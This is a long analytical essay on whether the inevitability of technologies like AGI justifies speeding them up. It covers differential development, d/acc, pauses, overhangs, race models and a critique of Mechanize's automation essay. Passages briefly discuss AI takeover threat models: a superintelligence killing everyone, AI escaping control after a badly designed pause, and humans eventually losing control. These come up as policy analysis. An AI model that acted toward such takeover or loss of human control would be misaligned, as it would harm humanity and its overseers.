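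Markets often steer technology toward safety on their own. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, suffered a series of crashes in the early 1950s and never recovered commercially, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Nielsen argues that markets are good at safety when the danger to customers is immediate and obvious, but bad at it when the harm falls on other people, takes decades or is hard to measure. He gives the example of refrigerators. Early models used ammonia, which could poison the household. Manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were much safer in a kitchen but turned out to damage the ozone layer. No individual customer had a reason to pay to protect it, so governments eventually had to agree on limits.

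Nielsen also worries that advocates of steering assume the cure for technology is usually more technology, which gives power to the people who understand and build it. For example, a town that wanted fewer cars might get airbags instead. Voluntary funding does not answer this worry. Accelerationists make the same assumption, and people who belong to neither group may feel that both are making decisions for them.

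### Defensive acceleration

The idea of spreading defences to make attacks pointless is more than two thousand years old. In China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mozi tried to talk rulers out of attacking each other. They also studied siege defence and helped cities under attack, though this didn't end the wars. Sandberg suggests that their work may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to reduce the harm from others.

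In 2022 Sandberg and four co-authors, led by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, published a preprint that tried to turn Bostrom's principle into something research funders could use. They wanted to reach people outside the small community that had been discussing it, as Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues explained in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*. Besides the technologies that increase a risk, they distinguish three kinds that can reduce it:

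- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. Examples are carbon capture at a coal-fired power station, or electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.
- Defensive technologies leave the danger as it is but limit the damage, as vaccines do.
- Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do for coal.

People may not use a safety technology even when they have it. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, took years to adopt them properly, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

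The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), by Sandbrink and colleagues, replaces Bostrom's term with the one in its title. In it, the approach depends on whether people can both anticipate a technology's effects and change the timing of its arrival. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible, a modest claim but enough to justify trying.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given the idea its most popular form, d/acc, which he defines as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He proposed it in late 2023 as an alternative to e/acc and reviewed its progress in *d/acc* (2025). Like the accelerationists, he is enthusiastic about technology and suspicious of concentrated power, but he wants people to speed up the technologies that are better for defending than for attacking. His November 2024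 talk, *The d/acc Vision*, opened a summit on fields that include pandemic protection, computer security, tools for working out what is true, and physical infrastructure that is harder to disrupt.

Buterin emphasises decentralisation partly in reply to people who associate safety with a powerful central authority. Air filters in every school reduce the risk from a new virus without anyone having to monitor biologists. This reply works best when a defence is cheap and each user can install it alone. It works less well against a threat that one careless laboratory could release on everyone, unless the defence can stop it wherever it spreads.

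### Steering in practice

The best evidence that steering can work comes from clean energy. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by nearly 90%. Governments that subsidised solar power when it was expensive therefore probably made it cheaper for everyone later. But lower prices also increase sales, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the fall the subsidies caused. The panels also became cheap too late to prevent a good deal of global warming.

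Encryption is a purer example, since people are building the defence before the danger exists. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption that protected the internet in the early 2020s. Cryptographers have designed replacements that should withstand such a machine, and the US standards agency, NIST, published its first three standards for them in August 2024. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic handled by Cloudflare, a large internet company, used this kind of encryption. But spies can store messages now and decode them later, so secrets that have to last for decades are at risk years before the computer arrives.

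Progress in biology has been less even. Sandberg recommends better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that companies do not unknowingly send someone the parts of a dangerous virus. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new and harmful abilities, until they had a new policy. He also gave officials 90 days to revise the rules on screening DNA orders, but they missed the deadline. Holding back the risky research was easier here than speeding up the protection, perhaps because the government was funding the research.

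Entrepreneurs have taken up Buterin's version. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for founders of defensive technology companies. Its co-founder Matt Clifford called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today". It is hard to tell whether such programmes reduce risk. A company can succeed commercially without making any defence available sooner, especially if someone else would have started a similar company. Disasters that a defence prevents also cannot be observed.

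### Delay is still possible

Steering includes slowing dangerous technologies down, which can be useful even if their arrival is inevitable. In the earlier example, delaying the danger by three years was exactly as useful as speeding up the defence by three years, even though the danger still arrived. A ban that is sure to fail in year 13 can't prevent the technology for ever, but it cuts the risk from 7.8% to 2%.

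Bostrom's early argument against bans seems too strong here. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also mentions ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced computer chips. In 2018, the US government pressed for limits on ASML's sales to China. Nielsen has no doubt that others can eventually copy the machines, but thinks it might take them well over a decade.

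Sandberg found no completely watertight ban in history, but cites the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people as an encouraging example. Governments agreed to it before any army had used these weapons on a battlefield. Most countries have supported the agreement, and interest in the weapons seems low, although some armies have developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Unlike AI, however, blinding lasers are an easy case because they have obvious victims and limited military value.

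People who work on AI have nevertheless asked for the means to slow it down. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of the leading Western AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders, signed a statement in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their support doesn't show that such tools would work, but they know the competition well, and many of them have a financial interest in speed.

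Buterin has suggested one such tool, a worldwide "soft pause" that would operate through industrial computer hardware. Coinlive reports that he proposes it alongside laws that make AI's users, deployers and developers liable for harm. Large AI chips would run only while they kept receiving approval from several international bodies. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The proposal is awkward for an advocate of decentralisation because it would give a few organisations control over the chips.

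It would also stop the computers researchers use to work on defences. If a pause delays the danger and the defence by three years each, they arrive in years 13 and 17, the gap is still four years, and the risk is still 7.8%. A pause makes people safer only if work on the defence continues during it.

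## When inevitability does support going faster

Some arguments for going faster combine inevitability with claims about danger. The four strongest come from debates about AI. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue for speeding up technology in general. The other three are arguments for hastening superintelligence ahead of other technologies, software ahead of chips, and a careful developer ahead of careless ones.

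### A danger that people must face anyway

In 2002, Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. His case relied on the claim that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what". In his list of ways humanity might suddenly die out, ordered roughly from most to least likely, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He thought destructive self-copying machines would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, and that a superintelligence could shorten the dangerous gap between the two by speeding up work on the defence.

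He allowed for one exception. If the best route to superintelligence is to copy human brains into computers, as some people think, nanotechnology might need to come first, because it would make the copying much easier.

The argument needs four premises:

1. People will build superintelligence sooner or later.
2. Building it will be about equally dangerous whenever they do it.
3. Until then, they face other dangers that build up over time.
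4. A superintelligence that works as intended would greatly reduce those other dangers.

Bostrom later called the two kinds of danger involved state risks and step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, so it grows with the time people spend in it. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

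Suppose that other dangers carry a state risk of 0.2% a year until superintelligence ends them, and that launching superintelligence carries a step risk of 10%.

| Plan | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving the launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in year 10 | 98.0% | 90% | 88.2% |
| Launch in year 30, no more safely | 94.2% | 90% | 84.8% |
| Launch in year 30, with half the launch risk | 94.2% | 95% | 89.5% |
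| Never launch, and end the other dangers by other means in year 30 | 94.2% | No launch | 94.2% |

If the launch is unavoidable and equally dangerous in both years, its risk doesn't affect the choice of date. That leaves only the state risk, which favours year 10. Inevitability matters to this argument because, if superintelligence is avoidable, never launching it may be the best plan.

But it isn't enough by itself, because waiting might make the launch safer. With these numbers, a twenty-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the launch risk from 10% to below about 6.3%.

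An argument for AI can also become irrelevant if superintelligence is inevitable, because showing that launching now is better than never launching doesn't help someone who has ruled out "never" to choose a date. Bostrom compares these two options in his 2026 paper on timing. He calculates that launching immediately would raise the life expectancy of people now alive even if it had almost a 97% chance of killing everyone. A 3% chance of living another 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years they can otherwise expect.

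By 2014 Bostrom had changed his mind about speed, at least as it affects humanity's long-term survival. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary written for an online reading group, he thought the state risks of life before AI were low compared with the step risk of AI itself. He therefore thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. He still thought people now alive had a reason to favor speed.

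The same summary reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of alien civilisations, so something must usually stop life from spreading across space. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, it probably isn't runaway AI, because an AI that took over a planet and then spread would be visible too. We may therefore face some other danger before we build superintelligence, and the state risk could be much higher than Bostrom supposed. But the obstacle might just as well be behind us, for example if life rarely begins. One reader also pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilisation without spreading through space.

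The premise that people must face superintelligence is in dispute. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord argues that a ban on superintelligence is possible, and so is a treaty on it between the United States and China. The state risks may also be changing. Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or fly huge swarms of armed drones. That danger is a reason to move quickly to something that can defend against such systems once they exist, but it is equally a reason not to build them in the first place.

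Even if all four premises hold, the argument is about order, so it recommends speed only for the protective technology.

### Less time in danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a broader case for going faster. Trammell is an economist, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. They start by assuming that the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe depends on the level of technology, and that technology will inevitably pass through every level in turn. People therefore can't skip the dangerous levels and can only affect how long they spend at each one.

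Suppose there are five levels of technology, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.1%, after which the world is safe. If each level lasts 20 years, the yearly risks add up to 26%, and humanity's chance of surviving them all is about e^−0.26, or 77%. If technology moves twice as fast, each level lasts ten years, the total is 13%, and the chance of survival rises to 88%. People living through the first 20 years would face more danger, though, because the risks in that period would add up to 4% instead of 2%.

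If technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. So in this simple model, going faster either helps or makes no difference.

Standing still does not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If such shocks kept recurring, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

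Their other mechanism explains why the danger might eventually fall. As people get richer, they value another car or holiday less and staying alive more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk can then rise at first and fall later. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar pattern for inequality.

For humanity to have any chance of long-term survival in this model, two conditions must hold:

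- Safety measures must be effective enough that a richer society could reduce the risk by spending all its extra wealth on them, without consuming less than before.
- The value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough. If each doubling of consumption improves people's lives as much as the last one did, they never become willing to give up enough of it, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Each doubling has to matter less than the one before.

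Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation that begins in 1949. In it, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today, peaks about 25 years later, and then falls. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. If technology suddenly leapt ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, a real but small gain for ten years' progress. A one-off risk of 1.1% from the leap itself would cancel the gain.

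One-off risks are the main difficulty for the argument. Running a series of dangerous experiments sooner doesn't by itself reduce their total risk, and hurrying them may increase it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the effect of speed on such risks is ambiguous, even with good policy. Speed is more likely to help when a single safety measure covers many experiments, as testing sewage for new diseases does, than when every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

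They also assume that everything relevant to the risk speeds up together, and they give an example in which it doesn't. Suppose technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is the number of years from now, while laws and safety tools improve on a fixed timetable that divides the danger by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, so humanity might survive. If faster growth raises k to 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Each level of technology is no more dangerous in itself, but people reach it sooner, when laws and safety tools have reduced the danger less.

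The paper is about speeding up everything, so it does not show that speeding up one dangerous technology is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves write that promoting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of viruses may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. Yet some people use the paper to support faster AI in particular. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, an article in a newsletter that favours economic growth, calls AI acceleration "the solution to AI risk" and presents the paper as a reason to think that faster may be safer.

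One of the main ways that growth makes people safer in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner, so the paper is not a case against regulation either. An accelerationist who wants growth for the sake of safety, but opposes the safety rules that growth is supposed to produce, can't use that part of the argument.

Critics raised other objections to earlier versions. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model made consumption the source of the danger, when the worst risks probably come from technology. The 2024 model answers this by making risk depend directly on technology. A reader raised a harder objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, arguing that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. If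 so, wealth alone won't reduce the danger.

A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that hurrying might backfire if the peak of the danger is very high and still far off. In the basic model this is wrong, because a high peak makes it more important to pass through quickly. But the worry is reasonable if people now alive matter most, since they may live through the rising danger and die before the safer years arrive.

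The argument is weaker for AI in 2026 than for technology in general. Companies are investing heavily in one field, so the acceleration is far from balanced, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other researchers who think that governments spend much too little on preventing catastrophes. They also qualify their main claim in a new version of the paper, writing that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025). Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they face a trade-off between the two, so the case for speed depends on whether growth is already above it.

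### The overhang

In 2023 OpenAI gave a different reason for building AGI early. Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* distinguished when AGI arrives from the speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI improves afterward. Many at the company thought an early arrival and a slow takeoff would be the safest combination. An early arrival would probably slow takeoff, Altman wrote, because there would be less of a "compute overhang", and a slow takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems and adapt.

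A compute overhang is computing power that AI developers could use but are not yet using. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year. If developers carry on, each year's best model can use about twice as much as the last. If they stop for five years, the first model after the pause can use 32 times as much as the last one before it. People would then face a sudden jump in AI ability without having learned from the models in between.

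This argument depends on inevitability, because the spare chips would do no harm if nobody ever built AGI. It also assumes that gradual progress is safer and that computing power keeps growing during a pause. The last assumption is the weakest, since AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips. If computing power grew by only 20% a year without their orders, the jump after five years would be about 2.5-fold instead of 32-fold. A pause that also covered chip factories and data centres might leave no overhang.

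Worry about an overhang is also a reason not to build chips faster. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed a larger overhang as one disadvantage of hardware progress. He also thought that plentiful computing power would let people build machine intelligence with less understanding of how it works, and would help small projects that care less about safety. He saw one possible advantage in a faster takeoff, since a single project might get far enough ahead to prevent a dangerous contest between several.

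So the overhang argument is also about order. It supports developing AI software early relative to hardware, which slowing down hardware would also achieve. But OpenAI has done a great deal to speed up hardware. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticised Altman for trying to increase the world's supply of chips after warning about an overhang. The critic later commented that the post had aged well, because OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025 alone.

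The build-out has weakened the argument that OpenAI made in 2023. If AI companies had slowed down then, there would probably be far fewer chips available now. But it has also made a badly designed pause more dangerous. If governments stopped companies from training new models today but let them keep running old ones, the companies would still have huge data centres, which they could switch back to training when the pause ended. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong. He warns that, in an extreme case, a pause might last until people could run superintelligence on ordinary home computers, when nobody could control it.

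Takeoff could also be fast without any spare chips, if AI systems take over AI research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents now did much of the troubleshooting. People still set the priorities and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. But if agents come to need less help, building early could bring a fast takeoff sooner rather than the gradual progress OpenAI had hoped for.

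### The careful developer

AI companies also argue that if someone is going to build a dangerous technology, it should be someone careful. Anthropic has described its strategy as a bet of this kind. It thinks that powerful AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but that if the technology is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

Aschenbrenner's essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, applies the argument to countries. He thinks that an authoritarian state could use superintelligence to conquer the world, and that the greatest risks come from a tight race, so "every month of lead will matter for safety too."

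This argument goes further than the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. On this view, who does the work matters, so a careful developer has a positive reason to take part. The argument succeeds only if the developer really is more careful than its rivals, has a good chance of getting ahead, and doesn't make the others much more reckless by taking part.

Suppose a careless company is going to build AGI with a 20% risk of disaster. A careful company, whose own AGI would carry a 10% risk, joins in and has an even chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 15%. But the two companies may now rush to beat each other and cut back on testing. If this raises their risks to 30% and 15%, the overall risk is 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

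*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on which side of a certain cut-off the industry is on. A cautious public developer can improve the outcome in some circumstances by joining the race. Mergers between firms, limits on resources and ways for firms to make binding promises can also help. So the argument for a careful developer joining the race can be right, but so can the argument for having fewer developers or giving them fewer resources.

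Better safety techniques do not necessarily solve the problem. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that selfish developers who value their own survival should still accept bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. If a new technique makes an early launch seem safe enough to them, they may launch when everyone else would rather wait.

A lead also makes people safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. Suppose a careful country could finish AGI in 2030 and its rival in 2032. It could spend up to two years on extra testing, but if it launches as soon as the system works, the lead makes no one safer. The country could gain another year by finishing in 2029, unless its rival responds by speeding up too. It could also widen its lead without bringing AGI any closer by stopping spies from stealing its research, which Aschenbrenner thinks American laboratories badly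 need to do.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubted that companies would slow down when it mattered. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat". The promise would sound generous, but the oil company could keep selling oil in the meantime. OpenAI could reply that it needs powerful models for its safety research, but this would justify building only as much capability as that research needs. Altman's statement does say that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models, and also that safety must advance faster relative to capability.

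Häggström is blunter, calling accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and regarding Amodei as an accelerationist. He wrote that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on the race to superintelligence, and therefore on whether Häggström, then 58, would live to be 65.

The record so far gives critics some support. Altman helped found OpenAI as an alternative to Google. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Each new company added a competitor. This doesn't prove the careful-developer argument was wrong, because nobody knows how Google would have behaved without these competitors. Some newcomers may have improved safety research or pushed their rivals to publish more about risks.

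At most one developer can be the most careful, so the argument gives the others a reason to hold back. OpenAI accepted this in principle in its 2018 charter, promising that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. If a company uses the argument to justify its own speed but cannot name any circumstances in which it would give way to a rival, it is treating the argument as a reason for itself to win.

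## The questions applied to one essay: "The future of AI is already written"

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work. It builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise tasks such as fixing faulty software, and sells them to the leading AI laboratories, which use the models' scores on these tasks to train them. The founders published *The future of AI is already written* in October 2025. The essay contains nearly every part of the argument for hastening in fewer than 2,000 words, so it is a good essay to test from beginning to end.

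### The argument in six steps

Barnett and colleagues begin with a choice between building AI agents that do entire jobs and building AI tools that help people do them. They call this a false choice. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical constraints and economic incentives settle which technologies people will develop, "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way".
2. Attempts to prevent a technology fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.
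3. AI that replaces workers offers such an advantage, and in the long run it will outcompete AI that only assists them.
4. So full automation is inevitable, and barriers can only delay it.
5. The upside of automating all jobs "will likely far exceed the costs".
6. Therefore it is desirable "to accelerate, rather than delay, the inevitable".

Barnett and colleagues support step 3 with an example about cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner helps a worker clean faster, but somebody still has to be in every room. Autonomous robots remove that limit, because a factory could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same logic applies to almost every job.

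Step 5 is a claim about value, so the essay does not simply derive an "ought" from an "is". Its argument also needs the premise that people should do what brings more good than harm, which most readers would grant, with some exceptions.

*The future of AI is already written* argues for step 5 much less than for the other steps. The section on why automation is desirable takes up about a tenth of the essay and consists mostly of hopes, such as longer lives for billions of people and an end to chronic pain. The only drawback it mentions is that human labour would stop being relevant. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, dismisses this part as "a paragraph and a half of possibilities".

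The conclusion follows from step 5 just as well without the first four steps. But those steps still matter, because they are meant to rule out preventing full automation or building assistants instead. If neither is possible, people can only choose between getting full automation sooner and getting it later.

### What has to be inevitable

To rule out preventing advanced AI, Barnett and colleagues need only show that its arrival is inevitable. That is fairly plausible, unless the main governments agree to stop developing it and keep to their agreement.

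"The future of AI is already written" can rule out assistants only if the form AI takes is inevitable too, which is harder to show. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software. Companies there might have trained AI to write programs directly in machine code, which people can hardly read, and programmers would probably have felt replaced. In our world, companies were able to train AI on large public collections of readable code that also record how people wrote and revised it, so programmers can inspect what the AI writes and work on it too. Unger and Narayanan want researchers to collect similar records for law, medicine and other fields, so that AI can show the steps in its work there as well.

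Their example shows that an accident of history can affect whether AI assists people or replaces them, but not that assistants would survive decades of competition with cheap machines that need no human help. Barnett and colleagues concede that, because its abilities are limited, AI will assist people in the short run. So both sides could be right about different periods, and there could be a real choice between tools and agents for some years.

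"Virtually every job" also needs a qualification, because full automation in the strictest sense may never happen if customers sometimes want a person to do the work. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but people still pay to watch humans play.

The date is very uncertain. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If their prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. AI might make robots cheaper much faster than that, but the thousand cleaning robots become inevitable only once they cost less than a thousand human cleaners with vacuum cleaners.

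### Can the course be fixed and the date open?

Barnett and colleagues write that people will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". They also write that people can delay the inevitable, and they want to hasten it. These claims seem to conflict, but their list of what is fixed covers the technologies, their order and the way they develop, and leaves out when they arrive. On this reading, people can speed up or delay a technology even though they can't prevent it.

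This makes the essay consistent, except for one awkward sentence. When the essay compares humanity to a stream, it lists "aggressively pursuing" certain technologies among the attempts at steering that can only cause delay, yet Mechanize is itself aggressively pursuing a technology. The sentence presumably means that pursuing technologies off the stream's course is futile.

However, this reading isn't enough to rule out steering. Suppose that reliable methods for controlling AI agents will arrive in 2043 and full automation in 2045. A company that brings automation forward by a year keeps the order the same but halves the time people have to put those methods into use, whereas working on the control methods instead could lengthen that time. So people can steer usefully without changing the order.

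To rule this out as well, Barnett and colleagues would have to say that all technologies speed up or slow down together. But their company sells products for automating work, not for advancing technology in general. As Drago points out, they are practising differential technological development themselves.

If others would initiate automation "in our absence", as the essay puts it, the founders deserve credit or blame only for how much sooner it arrives.

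### From "worth having" to "better sooner"

Step 5 compares a world with full automation to a world without it. But according to step 4, a world without it is impossible in the long run. Most of the benefits and costs will come whichever date people choose, so we can't use the comparison to decide which date is best.

One benefit in the essay does depend on when automation happens. If automation leads to cures for people "alive today", anyone who dies before the cures arrive misses them. To complete the argument, Barnett and colleagues would have to add that waiting would not make the transition safer or fairer by enough to justify those deaths.

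Barnett (2026), one of the three, gives the fullest answer so far in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. Barnett estimates that delaying AI by ten years would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. This estimate looks too high, since about 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in a decade, and even excellent medicine would not save all of them.

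Still, his figure lets us work out what would justify a delay. If ten years cost a billion lives, one year costs about 100 million. AI that killed everyone would cost about eight billion. Counting only people now alive, as he does, a one-year delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by

100 million ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 percentage points.

With 60 million deaths a year, the figure is 0.75 percentage points. Either figure is consistent with his being willing to wait one year for a ten-point cut in risk but unwilling to wait ten years for a one-point cut.

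So a year of preparation has to reduce the risk from AI by roughly one percentage point to be worth the delay. If the whole risk is only half a point, the delay would not be worth it even if it removed all of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks a year's work would remove a twentieth of it expects a reduction of one point, which is close to the borderline. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

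Barnett also argues, in reply to people who count future generations, that an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, so the loss would be the eight billion people alive now and not the whole future. A commenter, David Denkenberger, objected that a future run by AI would almost certainly be worth more or less than one run by humans, so it matters enormously which we get. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover might only postpone the loss of human control.

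That answer relies on inevitability again, and this time the loss of control has to be certain. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but pointed out that "probably" is not enough. Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support more than 10²³ lives, so even a 1% chance of humans keeping control for good would mean more than 10²¹ expected lives. Barnett can reply that nobody should base policy on guesses about the next billion years, which is his main argument anyway, but that argument doesn't need the claim that losing control is inevitable.

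### Does AI become safe through use?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) explain why they expect the risk to be manageable. The essay replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They think engineers will get only one try, because nobody will be left to correct the mistake after a superintelligence turns against people.

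Barnett and colleagues answer that cars and planes became safer because people used them, noticed problems and fixed them. They think the same has happened with language models, which became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also expect AI to pass through many stages between powerless and unstoppable. They suggest that Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily switch it off but it could not take over the world. People would have time to correct AI systems at a similar stage.

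This is a reasonable reply to Yudkowsky and Soares if progress is gradual, although a fault that appears only in very powerful systems could still escape notice. But it supports releasing AI in stages, not hurrying between them. Suppose people need six months to discover the worst faults in a new model. A developer that releases a new generation every year can fix those faults in the next one, but a developer that releases one every three months will already have released two more. In a comment on Barnett's 2026 post, titotal similarly argued that people find it harder to adapt when technology changes very quickly.

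*You Better Mechanize*, a commentary on the company's launch, identifies the missing premise. According to the commentary, the founders expect the problems to be "remarkably easy and not made harder if we accelerate AI development". Learning from experience may make them easier, but the founders still have to show that acceleration would leave enough time to learn.

### Who would benefit?

Two weeks after the original essay, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made a fuller case for step 5 in *Life after work*. They expect full automation to make wages collapse, perhaps to less than people need to live on, but they still expect most people to become much richer. People also get income from investments, rent and government payments, and an economy run by trillions of digital workers could provide far more of all three. They calculate that if output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it,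 the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

"The future of AI is already written" compares the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous pensions. In reply, Drago points out that many other countries with great natural wealth have treated their people badly, because rulers who live off oil or minerals have less need of a productive population. Qatar's citizens also belong to the group that runs the state. One of the main disputes is whether humans will still be in that position after full automation.

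Barnett and colleagues answer that rich countries already redistribute a great deal. Their public social spending rose from under 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. This is good evidence that wealthy societies can be generous, but it comes from a period when governments depended on their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Full automation could remove that dependence.

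"The future of AI is already written" concedes that people who own almost nothing when automation arrives may live badly or "perhaps even starve". It considers this risk small for citizens of rich democracies, but most of the world's people live elsewhere. Drago also quotes an earlier article in which Barnett wrote that humans might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AGI "may well be negative for human welfare" if they did.

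*Life after work* also draws a comparison with child labour, which declined as machines made families richer. Barnett and colleagues say the new wealth let society "make different choices" about childhood, so they accept that people can decide how to use a technology. Those decisions take time. Thousands of British children worked in the new textile mills for decades before Parliament passed the first effective limits on their hours in 1833. Laws passed before the machines came could have spared many of them. If the benefits of full automation depend on new welfare laws, a delay that gives governments time to pass them is worth something, though governments might waste that time.

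### Drago's reply

Drago calls the essay "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He thinks the view appeals to people because nobody has to feel responsible for the harm a predestined technology does. Barnett and colleagues never claim to be blameless, and their case for the benefits would be irrelevant if they thought nobody was responsible. But Drago is right that having an incentive to do something doesn't justify doing it.

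He also disputes their explanation that the people of ancient Mexico, who made wheeled figurines, had no carts because they had no animals to pull them. He objects that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The Maya also built broad, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long. Even if he is right, the example counts only against the claim that inventions come soon after they become possible, because someone might have built a Maya cart eventually.

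Drago anticipates that answer and calls it unfalsifiable. If every missing technology can be explained as still to come or not important enough, no evidence could refute determinism. Barnett and colleagues make the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in the title of another essay. They could meet Drago's objection by naming, in advance, technologies that must appear by a certain date if their theory is true.

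Drago's best example is AI itself. OpenAI started as a non-profit, with a billion dollars promised by donors who expected no return. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when it might have earned more by keeping it secret. He concludes that choices like these brought general intelligence decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, since cheaper chips would soon have attracted other researchers. But if he is even partly right, a few people have already moved AI forward relative to other technologies. That counts against the claim that the order of technologies is fixed, and it should encourage anyone who wants to hasten AI.

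Drago's argument about recruitment is weaker. Marx wrote a pamphlet to start a revolution he thought was bound to happen, Calvin preached to people whose fate he thought God had already settled, and Mechanize advertises for engineers. Drago infers that people who really believe in inevitability have no need to do anything. This is the lazy argument again, and Chrysippus's answer applies here too. But Drago has a good point about scarcity. He reports that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and the researcher said no. If a few people are worth that much, their decisions could considerably change when the technology arrives.

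Drago wants talented people to build three things instead: AI loyal to individual users, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and powerful tools for narrow purposes, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which works on the first of these, so he has a commercial interest too. He hopes makers of assistants will improve their products faster because they have more customers, but he doesn't guarantee it.

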